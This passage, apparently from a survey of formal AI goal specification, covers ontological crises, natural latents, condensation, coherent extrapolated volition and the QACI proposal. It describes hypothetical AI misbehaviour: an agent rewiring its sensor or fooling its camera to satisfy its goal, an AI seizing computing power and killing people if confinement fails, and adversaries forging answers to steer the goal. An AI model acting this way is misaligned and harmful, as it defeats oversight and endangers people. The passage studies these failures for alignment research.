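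De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also uses only the structure of the two models and ignores the names of their states. Suppose the greenhouse controller's old model distinguishes red bulbs from white ones, but a bulb's colour never affects any sensor or anything else in the model. A mapping that swaps red and white then scores as well as one that doesn't, so a goal of growing red bulbs could turn into a goal of growing white ones.

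### Sensor readings and what they are about

A designer could avoid ontological crises by defining the goal in terms of percepts, which stay the same when the agent changes its model. De Blanc rejects this because we care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal only stands in for them. Arbital points out that if we ask for pictures of diamonds, the AI can build a device that takes over its camera and shows it pictures of diamonds.

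Suppose the greenhouse controller has a sensor that reports how well the seedlings are doing. Running the heater keeps them alive and produces a reading of 8, while rewiring the sensor produces a reading of 100 and lets them die. An agent that maximises the predicted reading rewires the sensor. An agent that predicts what will happen to the seedlings and evaluates the result with its current utility function scores running the heater at 8 and rewiring the sensor at 0, so it runs the heater.

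This solves what Abram Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward. The hard problem arises when the utility function refers to what people like, because the agent may be able to change what they like. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general task as finding stable pointers to value. Such a pointer refers to what people want and keeps working as the AI learns and looks for shortcuts.

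Demski's post *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) applies this to goals about the environment, using the case of an AI trained on labelled examples to build bridges. If the AI learns to recognise bridge-building in its camera images, it can meet its learned goal by showing the camera a video of bridge-building. Its trainers could label videos as failures, but they can't foresee every trick a more capable version will find.

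A better design has two learned parts. One models the world and is trained only to predict well, and the other learns which states of that model count as building a bridge. The AI should then reject a new trick because no bridge exists in its model. If the model changes, causing an ontological crisis, the AI can relearn the second part from the original examples without new labels.

But people have to label the examples, and the AI could learn that the goal is "whatever those people labelled as a bridge in this set of examples". This fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept, and better if the people make mistakes. Suppose they mislabel 10 examples out of 1,000. The hypothesis that the labels mark real bridges, with a 1% error rate, gives the full set of labels a probability of about $2^{-81}$. A hypothesis about the labels themselves can give it a probability of 1. With AIXI's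 simplicity prior, the intended hypothesis would have to be at least 81 bits shorter to end up more probable.

More examples of tricks wouldn't help, because any example that people label as a failure is also a failure according to the wrong hypothesis. Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. The two hypotheses give different answers about those worlds. For this to work, the AI would have to explain what it has learned in terms that people understand.

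### True names and natural latents

John Wentworth, whose research plan begins with a theory of agents and their concepts, looks for "true names", mathematical definitions that stay accurate under heavy optimisation. For example, suppose we want an AI's published output $Y$ to reveal nothing about a secret $X$, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If we required only zero correlation between the two, the AI could publish $Y = X^2$, which is uncorrelated with $X$ but shows whether $X$ is 0. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another, is 0.92 bits in this case. It is zero only when the variables are independent, so requiring it to be zero would rule out any such leak, however hard the AI optimised.

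"Diamond" and "live seedling" have no such definition yet. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model of the world must also be present in another. They think concepts converge in practice, partly because babies learn words from a handful of examples and so must already have identified most of the things a word might mean.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observables with unobserved variables of its own, called latents. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

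- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either observable is enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$. In the approximate version, the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, which is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing $X_i$, is at most a small $\varepsilon$ for each $i$.

For example, suppose that frost and no frost are equally likely in the greenhouse. Two groups of thermometers measure whether there is frost, and each thermometer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Given whether there is frost, the two groups are independent, so frost meets the mediation condition exactly. Before anyone reads the thermometers, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about frost. Reading one group leaves 0.47 bits if the group has one thermometer, 0.14 bits if it has three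 and 0.005 bits if it has nine. With nine thermometers in each group, frost is very nearly a natural latent.

Now suppose that Bob has no concept of frost and explains the readings in some other way. Provided his latent $\Lambda^B$ makes the two groups independent, with an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$, and Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ has a redundancy error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, Wentworth and Lorell prove that

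$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

If Bob's latent mediates exactly, knowing it leaves less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about frost.

The proof is short when there are no errors. If Alice's latent is redundant, she can calculate it from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone and get the same answer. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given Bob's latent, so the two calculations are too. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

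The converse also holds. If Alice's latent mediates but isn't redundant, she has no guarantee that Bob's latent determines it. Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since conditioning on either makes the two observables independent. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's in both cases, hers must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone.

This guarantee applies only if Alice and Bob already agree on what $X_1$ and $X_2$ are. If these are camera images, any natural latent can be calculated from a single image, so a goal defined using that latent can't distinguish a diamond from a perfect picture of one. For the goal to distinguish them, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would have to be parts of the world outside the camera, and both agents would need to divide up the world in the same way. The theorem also doesn't help us find the function that turns Bob's latent into Alice's, which could be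 very hard to compute.

The errors are also averages over ordinary conditions. An AI with a goal about frost could warm one group of thermometers with a lamp. The two groups would then give different readings, and the calculation showing that frost is a natural latent would no longer apply. A natural latent is therefore not necessarily a true name.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed Wentworth's earlier work on natural abstractions, from which natural latents developed, and shared its aim. He thought that even a superintelligence would need the concept of energy, or something equivalent, to predict a gas unless it could simulate every particle, and that "tree" and "window" might be similar in some weaker way. But he found the mathematics disappointing. The theorem he examined shows that the variables in an infinite sequence eventually carry no information about one another beyond what a conserved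 quantity provides. It does not apply to a finite number of variables, so it does not cover the finite number of windows in the world. He also suspected that defining a window by what one could infer about it from other windows was circular.

In discussion, Wentworth accepted that the earlier theorem needed infinitely many variables. The theorem in *Natural Latents* needs only two and gives its errors in bits, so it avoids this objection. But the theorem doesn't settle whether windows are enough like a gas for the approach to work. Wentworth and Lorell's own examples are mostly gases, dice and coins.

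### Condensation

A natural latent is a single concept shared by everything under discussion, whereas a model of the world contains many concepts that apply to different things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with many concepts at once. Demski explains it in his review *Condensation* (2025) by describing an information desk. Guests can ask one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest arrives, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The clerks can store as much text as they like, and they try only to minimize how much they have to fetch.

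Ordinary compression makes the whole store as small as possible, but answering one question then often requires unpacking everything. Condensation instead favours stores in which typical questions can be answered from a few pieces of information. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, gives the example of a written number, where a leading minus sign shows at once that the number is negative.

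Jan Kirchner's post *Elementary condensation* (2026) works through a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen from two options in that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". This gives four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch, depending on how the bits are stored.

| Way of storing the words | Asked for word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
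|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged only 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the third way reaches the lowest possible cost for every set of questions. It also has the topic as a separate concept and connects it to the right words.

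In general, let $\Lambda_B$ be the contents of the notebook tagged with exactly the questions in $B$. A clerk who fetches it has also fetched every notebook with those tags and more, so $\Lambda_B$ need only add to what they contain. The expected cost of a set of questions $Q$ with answers $X_Q$ is

$$\sum_{B \cap Q \neq \emptyset} H(\Lambda_B \mid \text{all } \Lambda_C \text{ with } C \supsetneq B) \;\ge\; H(X_Q).$$

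A perfect condensation reaches the lower limit for every $Q$. This is possible only if the answer to any one question reveals the contents of every notebook tagged with that question, just as seeing "cat" reveals that the topic is animals. The redundancy condition for natural latents is similar.

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem compares two people's stores of notebooks, which organise the same answers. For any set of questions, each person's collection is every notebook in their store tagged with at least those questions. If both stores are perfect condensations, each collection determines the contents of the other. For imperfect stores, the theorem limits how much uncertainty about one person's collection remains after seeing a somewhat larger collection from the other's store.

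*Research directions in condensation*, a later post by Eisenstat, relaxes the requirement that a single answer reveal everything. For example, a set of dice might have unknown biases, with each observation being the sum of rolls of two of them. One observation reveals little about either die, but many observations together can determine every bias. If the dice affect sufficiently different sets of observations, two people who condense the data well will have concepts that match one to one.

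The match between two models' variables can be looser when concepts at different scales overlap. In a picture of a tree, one variable might describe the position of the whole tree and another the shape of a branch, but the pixels that show the branch also help to locate the tree. Two good models might divide this information differently, so that each variable in one model corresponds to a few in the other. A goal about the branch could then become partly about the rest of the tree.

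Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. He would prefer a theory of what agents have in common, though Demski notes that the current mathematics of condensation singles out a correct set of concepts when its conditions hold. Those conditions can fail, since some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. Condensation also does not account for how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks, and Demski finds the rule for fetching them artificial.

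Kirchner tested the cost measure on small language models and on artificial data with seven known concepts. On the artificial data, a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding concepts in a neural network, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. Another method did better when the shared concept was which one of 50 words had appeared earlier in the text, because the autoencoder split that one concept into many. Kirchner didn't test the objectivity theorem, which would require checking whether two good representations agree.

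### Pointing at concepts or at data

Demski hopes that theories like these will let researchers define agency and corrigibility in terms that still apply after a change of ontology, which is as necessary for corrigibility as it is for diamonds. An AI that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers, but Arbital points out that it would first have to find them in its new model. If it defines programmers as made of classical atoms, it may conclude that it has no programmers.

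The theorems support this hope only if concepts such as "programmer" or "accepting correction" are natural latents or pieces of a good condensation. Any other model that met the theorems' conditions would then contain the same information. But Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat don't show that agency or correction qualifies. An AI that could choose its programmers or influence their instructions would also test the definitions far more severely than the example with two groups of thermometers does.

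Tamsin Leake thinks a formal goal should refer to an exact piece of data, such as a particular file, because that is easier than referring to diamonds. Leake considers pointing at concepts inside an AI's model the wrong approach. In a related argument, a commenter on Arbital's page says that serious proposals for indirect goals define the goal through perceptions, so an AI that adopts a new theory of physics can relearn what a programmer is by the same process it first used. The commenter regards much of the problem as an artefact of the diamond example, though getting an AI to care about the real world at all still seems difficult.

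Leake is right that a file is easier to identify. Suppose a file contains 1,000 random bits, and the world has 2<sup>300</sup> places where a file could be and 2<sup>100</sup> simple ways to read the bits at each place. The chance of finding the same string anywhere by accident is then at most about 2<sup>−600</sup>. A complicated way of reading could "find" the file in any rock by containing the whole string, but it would be about 1,000 bits longer, so a simplicity prior would give it almost no weight. Diamonds and live seedlings have no such exact signature.

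A goal about a file can also keep its meaning under the change of physics that makes the diamond-maximiser fail. If our world is a simulation on an enormous computer, the AI's rule detects no carbon in it, because the rule counts only atoms with the label 6. But the simulation does contain the file's bits, and a short enough program could read them there, so the goal would still refer to something in our world.

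However, an exact string is easy to copy as well as to recognise. A backup of the file fits the description perfectly, and so does a copy made by inhabitants of another universe who want to influence the AI, as in the attack on simplicity priors. A goal that refers to a file must therefore also specify which copy is meant, however long the file is.

QACI locates its data by searching possible worlds for an exact string. Finding the right copy of that string does not define concepts such as "live seedling". QACI leaves those concepts to a person who already understands them and whose answers define its goal. The formula then needs a mathematical definition of what that person would have answered.

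## Defining the goal as what people would conclude

Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for defining a goal as whatever a specified process of reflection would conclude, instead of listing what is good. This approach suits people who expect some of their present moral opinions to be wrong. As Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* points out, someone can sincerely believe that an act is right and be mistaken. Few people would want to be bound for a million years by a definition of "right" that they made up on the spot.

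### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is informal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. An AI that gave him box A would do what he asked but would not help him get the diamond.

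In this case the extrapolated Fred differs from the real one by a single fact. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we want to know how he would design a safe AI. He would need years of education first, and the design he chose would depend on how his life went in those years. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread". He uses "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

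Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had developed further in each other's company. For example, Fred might decide to kill Steve and explain that Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

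The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, but a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a particular future. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

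Yudkowsky gives no mathematics for the extrapolation and describes its main step only as "something complicated". He warns that giving a procedure the right name achieves nothing, because the same name could be given to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets how its leaves wave. He expected developers to teach an already intelligent AI to extrapolate, and thought it hopeless to write the procedure as an ordinary program. The AI would therefore have to interpret words like "wish" and "knew more", and a complete formal goal can't contain such words.

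### Christiano's simulated person

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, avoided those words by specifying a person and a computer instead of defining better thinking. The construction has five steps:

1. Researchers record detailed data about a real person's brain.
2. The goal defines $H$ as the simplest mathematical model that fits the data.
3. The goal defines $T$, an ideal computer with unlimited memory and time. The standard definition of a Turing machine is enough for this, as is a definition of the Python programming language without memory limits.
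4. $H$ interacts with $T$ for as long as it likes. The simulated person might start by building a pleasant place to work, then make copies of themselves or simulate colleagues, and study ethics with them for centuries.
5. The process outputs a number, $U$, and the AI's goal is to make $U$ as large as possible.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post that criticises the construction, compares it to defining $n$ as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is an exact definition even though nobody can work out the number.

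In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, the post in which he announced the idea, Christiano explains how a fixed calculation with no inputs could guide an AI. The simulated people can simulate the AI as well, watch how it reasons, and output a high number if it does what they want, such as replacing itself with a better-designed agent. The AI's choice then affects $U$ in the way that an agent's choice affects an accurate prediction of that choice in Newcomb's problem.

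A commenter worried that the AI would also use this link to its own advantage, by getting the simulated people to settle on a number that was easy to maximise. Another replied that the people shouldn't simulate the AI, or run any other dangerous program, until they understand it well enough to do so safely. Safety would then depend on the simulated people's caution as well as on the formula.

The person could also start a program that never finishes, which would leave $U$ undefined. Christiano suggests that $T$ could stop anything that runs for more than, say, a million years. But the simulated people will eventually want to run longer calculations than any fixed limit allows, so he doesn't think any safeguard can be complete.

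Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He also thought that a precise goal would let people make precise objections. He did not consider the goal an adequate solution to controlling AI, and advised against building an AI with it.

### QACI in outline

QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval" and is pronounced "quashy". It replaces the brain model with a real person. Suppose someone saves a question in a computer file, and a person opens it, thinks for a day and saves an answer in a second file. The goal depends on what the person would have saved if the first file had contained a different question. The interval is the time between saving the two files.

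Leake and Persson (2023), in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, express this without words like "file", "person" or "our world". Their formula contains three long bit strings. The string $q$ is the original question file, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are "observations", large collections of data that help to identify our world. Leake and Persson produce $\mu_1$ before $q$, and $\mu_2$ after $q$ but before they start the AI. They expect the observations to include an explanation of the plan, the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model.

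### Weighting the possible worlds

The formula covers every universe that a computer could simulate. In Leake and Persson's sketch, a universe $\alpha$ is a starting tape for a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised quantum computer that can run any program. If we read the tape as a binary number $N$, the weight of the universe is

$$w(\alpha) = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{1}{(N+1)^2}.$$

An extra bit roughly doubles $N$, so it divides the weight by about four, whereas in AIXI's prior an extra bit halves the weight. The weight of a moment within a universe also falls with the square of the number of steps before it. Leake and Persson chose a slow decline so that our own moment would not have negligible weight. A moment $10^{60}$ steps into a universe has a weight of about $10^{-120}$, but if the weight halved at every step, it would be $2^{-10^{60}}$.

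The formula must also say what counts as the future of a given state of the world. The sketch gives a state $\omega'$ the following weight as a future of $\omega$:

$$F_\alpha(\omega)(\omega') = c\sum_{n,m} t(n)\,t(m)\,s(n,\omega)\,s(n+m,\omega').$$

Here $t(n)$ is proportional to $1/(n+1)^2$, $c$ is a constant, and $s(n,\omega)$ is the probability that the universe is in state $\omega$ after $n$ steps.

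This part of the sketch seems to contain a mistake. It calculates both probabilities from the beginning of the universe, so the formula checks that $\omega'$ comes later than $\omega$ but not that it develops from $\omega$. If the world with the substituted question never occurs in the universe's history, the formula gives it no future. If it occurs in one quantum branch, later states in all the other branches count as its future too. Calculating the second probability by running the universe forward from $\omega$ would probably fix this. A reader can see the intended meaning, but an AI built to maximise the formula would use it as written.

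### Finding and replacing the question

To locate a string $b$ in a state of the world $\omega$, the formula considers pairs of programs. The program $f$ splits $\omega$ into the string and everything else, which Leake and Persson call $\tau$. The program $g$ puts a string and the rest back together. They must satisfy

$$f(\omega) = (b, \tau) \quad\text{and}\quad f(g(b'', \tau)) = (b'', \tau) \text{ for every string } b'' \text{ as long as } b.$$

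Suppose the whole world is the six bits 011010, and the string 11 is stored in the second and third places. Then $f$ returns 11 and the remaining bits, 0010. To find what the world would be if the string were 00, we give $g$ the string 00 and the same remaining bits, and it returns 000010.

The second condition excludes a program that contains a copy of $b$ and always returns it, because the program's output wouldn't change when $g$ inserted another string. The condition doesn't exclude programs complicated enough to "find" the file in any rock, but a simplicity prior gives those almost no weight.

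A location is the function $\gamma$ that takes any replacement string $b'$ and returns the changed world $g(b', \tau)$. In simplified notation, its weight is

$$L(\gamma) = \sum_{f,g} K(f,g \mid \xi)\,\sum_{\omega}\,\delta(\omega)\;\underset{b'}{\text{average}}\;\frac{S(\omega, \gamma(b'))}{R(g) + R(f)}.$$

$K$ gives more weight to simpler programs. The string $\xi$ holds information that several searches can share, such as how to read the memory of a particular laptop, so the formula penalises its complexity only once. $R$ is the time each program takes to run on the changed world. $S$ measures how much history the changed world shares with the original, so it favours small changes, such as different bits in a computer's memory, over changes that would need a different past.

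The distribution $\delta$ specifies which times to search, such as the future of some earlier state. For each pair of programs, the inner sum includes only the states with the highest $\delta$ among those where $f$ finds the string. Leake and Persson intend this to select the copy closest in time, so that an attacker can't take over the search by making another copy later. But this comparison applies only to one pair of programs in one universe, so it doesn't exclude copies in other universes, or copies in ours that a different pair of programs would find.

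### From the answer to an action

Once the formula has a location $\gamma_q$ for the question file, $\gamma_q(q')$ is the world in which the file contains $q'$ instead. The formula then searches the future of that world for an answer. The weight of a possible answer $\pi$ is

$$Q(\pi \mid q') = \sum_{\gamma_r} L(\gamma_r), \quad\text{searching the future of } \gamma_q(q') \text{ for } \text{Hash}(\pi \,\|\, q') \,\|\, \pi.$$

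The symbol $\|$ joins two strings. The hash is a long string calculated from the answer and the question together. It serves as a signature, meant to show that somebody produced this answer for this question.

The substituted question, $q'_0$, is a short instruction such as "return a good scoring of actions". The person must answer in a formal mathematical language, and the formula discards anything that doesn't parse. A valid answer defines a function $u$ that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1.

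The person doesn't have to solve ethics in a day, because the answer can use the universe $\alpha$, the location $\gamma_q$ and the string $\xi$, which are all that is needed to ask another question. So the person can save notes and return an expression that means "whatever I would have answered if the file had contained these notes". Repeating this 36,500 times would give a century of thought. This may be why Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* has a heading for QACI as a way of implementing coherent extrapolated volition.

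Different universes and locations can lead to different scoring functions. If $A(u)$ is the total weight of the answers that define $u$ for a given location, the overall weight of $u$ is

$$m(u) = \sum_{\alpha,\,\xi,\,\gamma_1,\,\gamma_2,\,\gamma_q} w(\alpha)\,K(\xi)\,L(\gamma_1)\,L(\gamma_2)\,L(\gamma_q)\,\frac{A(u)}{\sum_v A(v)},$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are locations for the two observations. The sum includes only cases in which the question comes after $\mu_1$ and before $\mu_2$. The simplest way to combine the functions is to average them, which gives an action $a$ a final score of $\sum_u m(u)\,u(a)$.

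The AI makes its best guess at an action with a high score, outputs that action and stops. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake suggests that the action could be a Linux command and expects the command to build and start a better AI. The plan therefore relies on the first AI being able to judge whether it can trust a successor.

### An adversary with a tenth of the weight

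Suppose the formula finds the question file in three places. Two are genuine readings of the author's computer, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3. The third, with a weight of 0.1, is a copy made by inhabitants of another universe who want to influence the AI, as in the malign-prior argument. The AI has two possible actions, and for now the scores have no limit.

| Location | Weight | Good action | Bad action |
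|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reading 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest reading 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversary's copy | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Weighted average | | 0.9 | 10 |

The bad action wins by 10 to 0.9, although 90% of the weight is against it, because the adversary uses bigger numbers. Leake and Persson prevent this by allowing only scores between 0 and 1. The adversary can then give the bad action a score of at most 1, so the bad action gets at most 0.1 and the good action wins.

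The limit doesn't help if the honest answers use only a small part of the range. Suppose they give the good action 0.52 and the bad one 0.50, while the adversary still gives them 0 and 1. The good action then averages 0.468 and the bad one 0.55. With these weights, the adversary wins whenever the honest scores for the two actions differ by less than one ninth. Rescaling every function so that its best action scores 1 and its worst 0 would prevent this. Leake and Persson's formula doesn't do this, though an honest person who knew how it worked could rescale their own answer.

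The formula does normalise the weight of the answers at each location, by dividing $A(u)$ by its total. Suppose the honest answers are hard to find and have a total weight of 0.001 at each location, while the adversary makes its answer easy to find, giving it a weight of 0.1. Without normalisation, the three locations would contribute 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.01, and the adversary would have about 92% of the influence. Normalisation restores the original weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But a location with no valid answer contributes nothing, so if a mistake in the formal language made both honest answers invalid, only the adversary's answer would count.

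Leake and Persson haven't settled on averaging and also consider Rose, a bargaining rule proposed by Diffractor, which they hope would make threats between scoring functions harder. A commenter on *an argument against indirect normativity* argues that distant blackmailers could take control of any AI whose decision theory makes it vulnerable to threats, whether or not its goal is indirect. If so, changing how the formula combines scores would remove only some of the danger.

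### The unbounded-oracle test

Leake considers a formal goal good enough if an oracle with unlimited computing power, able to solve any mathematical problem exactly, would act well when given that goal. To pass this test, QACI must give its highest score to an action that people would want.

The result is a fact about the goal, since it doesn't depend on how any particular AI reasons. If the oracle would do harm, a better AI pursuing the same goal won't help. If the oracle would act well but a real AI behaves badly, the fault is in the AI.

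Leake calls a goal "eventually aligned" if it is aligned from some level of capability upwards. Many other goals are aligned only up to some level. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that learns to make people smile. It might be pleasant to interact with while it is weak, but a powerful version might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

Eventual alignment doesn't guarantee anything about how an AI behaves before it reaches the required level. Commenters on Christiano's proposal discussed this problem at length. An AI that doesn't yet know what the reflection would conclude can still see that energy and computers would help it find out, and it might take them at people's expense. One commenter thought an AI clever enough to take over the world could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. Another pointed out that an AI with this goal starts with no understanding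 of human values, so it has no moral guidance in the meantime.

Leake accepts that QACI has this problem. The formula refers to our world only to locate the person, and assigns no value to anything in it. Leake writes that the AI would kill everyone, if it could, to get more computing power for its calculation. The plan therefore requires people to confine the AI so tightly that it can affect the world only through its one action. A goal could pass the oracle test and still be deadly to pursue if the confinement failed. Leake suggests that controlling the order in which the AI gains abilities could perhaps keep it safe throughout, but this is only an outline.

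Scoring actions instead of whole worlds may help with weaker systems. Orthogonal's researchers hope that an AI too weak to change the world by itself would output something modest that still scores well, such as a textbook or advice for people.

Leake also lists other candidates for formal goals. An insulated goal-program is a self-contained program, such as a simulated world, that the AI would aim to run. This goal requires a definition of running a program, but not of anything outside the program. The universal alignment test relies on the possibility that our universe is a simulation in which someone is testing the AI. It requires definitions of a parent universe and of control over resources there, and a way to compare those resources with what the AI could obtain in our universe. Two others, PreDCA and MetaEthical.AI, derive the goal from people the AI can identify.

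### The missing signature function

Leake and Persson say that their formalization has most of the critical details filled in. One that it lacks is the hash function that signs the answers. They assume that a suitable function exists and list what it must do:

- The AI must be unable to compute it by any method, however clever, while people outside the AI can compute it cheaply enough to use it.
- It must take longer to compute than the honest programs for finding an answer can afford to run.
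- It should rarely give two inputs the same signature.

A commenter on the post asked what cryptographic signing was for, and these conditions suggest an explanation. Without a signature, any text in the right format could count as an answer, including one written by an AI that somebody starts in the world where the question was substituted. The first condition stops the AI from signing such a text. The second stops the search programs from forging signatures, because the formula gives less weight to programs that take longer to run.

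Leake and Persson suggest a function that only a quantum computer can calculate, with the AI confined to ordinary computers. They set the signature's length at $2^{31}$ bits, or about 268 megabytes. An answer must be as long as the question it replaces, so both files would have to be larger than that.

The first condition is hard to reconcile with a goal meant for an arbitrarily capable AI. The function has to be a program that always finishes, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. The function therefore protects the answers only while people have a resource the AI lacks. That protection would end if the AI got a quantum computer, and the plan expects the AI to build more capable successors.

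The search also favours answers that appear sooner, which provides a second defence against forgery. In Leake and Persson's sketch, a forged answer that appears ten times as long after the question as the real one has about a hundredth of the weight, all else being equal. This wouldn't stop an AI that wrote its answer before the person had finished thinking. Leake and Persson say they might later find a formal way to check that neither the AI nor the search programs are computing the signature.

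Orthogonal's progress on these problems is hard to judge from outside. Its founding statement, *orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization*, calls unlisted posts a reasonable default for sharing its work with outsiders, because the work might help others build more capable AI.

### Whether the person reaches good conclusions

Even a formula that perfectly captures a person's answer is a bad goal if the answer is bad. Commenters on Christiano's proposal described many ways the simulated person could go wrong. The person might resent being locked up for decades with a moral question and answer wrongly out of spite. They might use unlimited computing power to create perfect companions and never return to the question. Small early choices about the simulated surroundings could change everything that follows. The person might also conclude that selfishness is justified and have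 the AI serve the simulated people instead of the real ones.

Christiano replied that the person could create a comfortable environment and a community of colleagues. Another commenter objected that the person would then have to organise a society and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting before getting to the original question. Christiano himself noted that the person would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which could change their views about whether people in such situations matter.

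QACI avoids some of this because the person works in ordinary surroundings for a short time and can talk to real colleagues. But they may still realise that their world is the hypothetical one, because they will know that the original file was supposed to contain something else.

Long reflection also means passing notes through many intervals. If each day had a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the notes beyond repair, they would have less than a 3% chance of surviving a century. The person would need ways to catch errors, such as asking the same question in several forms and comparing the answers, or rejecting answers that fail a check. The formula allows this because an answer can depend on the whole range of possible replies to a further question, not just the most likely one.

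*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the construction hides moral choices in technical ones. Somebody has to decide whose brain to use, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long, and any of these could change the result. It isn't obvious, for example, whether the model should include hunger. The blogger is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, but the capacity to suffer is part of what makes people care about others. The blogger prefers coherent extrapolated volition because it consults everyone.

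These choices would matter less if most people ended up with the same values. A commenter on *all we need is a pointer* is 60% confident that nearly everyone, including the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and Mao Zedong, would reach almost the same values if they were rational enough. If that is wrong, the commenter says, the only sure way to get a result you like is to be the person whose values the AI extrapolates. The commenter finds it reassuring that alignment researchers are the most likely candidates.

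QACI doesn't have to rely on one person's values. The person being asked could answer with a formula that gives everyone a say, and could spend many intervals working out how to write it. But that person would have to want to do this, and the mathematics doesn't determine who is chosen.

### Guessing at an answer nobody can calculate

Nobody could evaluate either Christiano's formula or QACI's exactly. *The formal goal is a pointer* responds that a formal goal only has to point to our values strongly enough, and doesn't need to contain them or be easy to calculate. It argues that this is enough because an AI that keeps improving itself will eventually learn what people value as part of understanding the world, whatever its own goal is.

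Leake makes a similar point with an example from the dialogue. Suppose someone defines a room and the people in it by simulating the universe from its beginning, and asks whether a boy there is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Calculating the answer exactly would mean computing the history of the universe up to that moment, but anyone who understands the question can make a good guess. Another character objects that people find this easy because they are people. Leake answers that an AI could always ask them. However, the first AI is confined and produces only one action, so it can't ask anyone before it acts. It would have to judge for itself that it should build a successor that asks people.

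Christiano argued that an AI could avoid torturing people without calculating $U$, as long as it could follow our reasons for expecting torture to make $U$ low. A commenter answered with a variation on his construction in which the goal contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, long enough to identify the data uniquely, and $H$ begins by searching for data that match it. $U$ has the same value as before, and we can still conclude that torture would lower it, but an AI that can't break the hash can't reach that conclusion from the definition alone. When another participant suggested that the AI could ask people, the commenter wondered what it would ask, since nobody has a formal definition of torture.

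The variation shows that a goal can refer to the right thing and still be useless to the AI following it. An AI may know a lot about human values without realising that its formula refers to them. QACI's observations could help, since they include a plain-language explanation of the plan and a large amount of information about our world. The AI would still have to recognise that its formula is the one the explanation describes, and that the person with the file is one of the people it has read about.

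## Working out the goal from the people an agent observes

QACI takes its goal from a person's answer to a question. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA and June Ku's MetaEthical.AI would instead derive the goal from a description of the physical world. If a mathematical theory of agency could identify which physical processes are agents and what each one wants, a formal goal could be "what this person wants". In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said she wants a theory of agents that covers humans as well as machines partly because it could be used to formalise how an AI learns values from people.

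### Which programs is the universe running?

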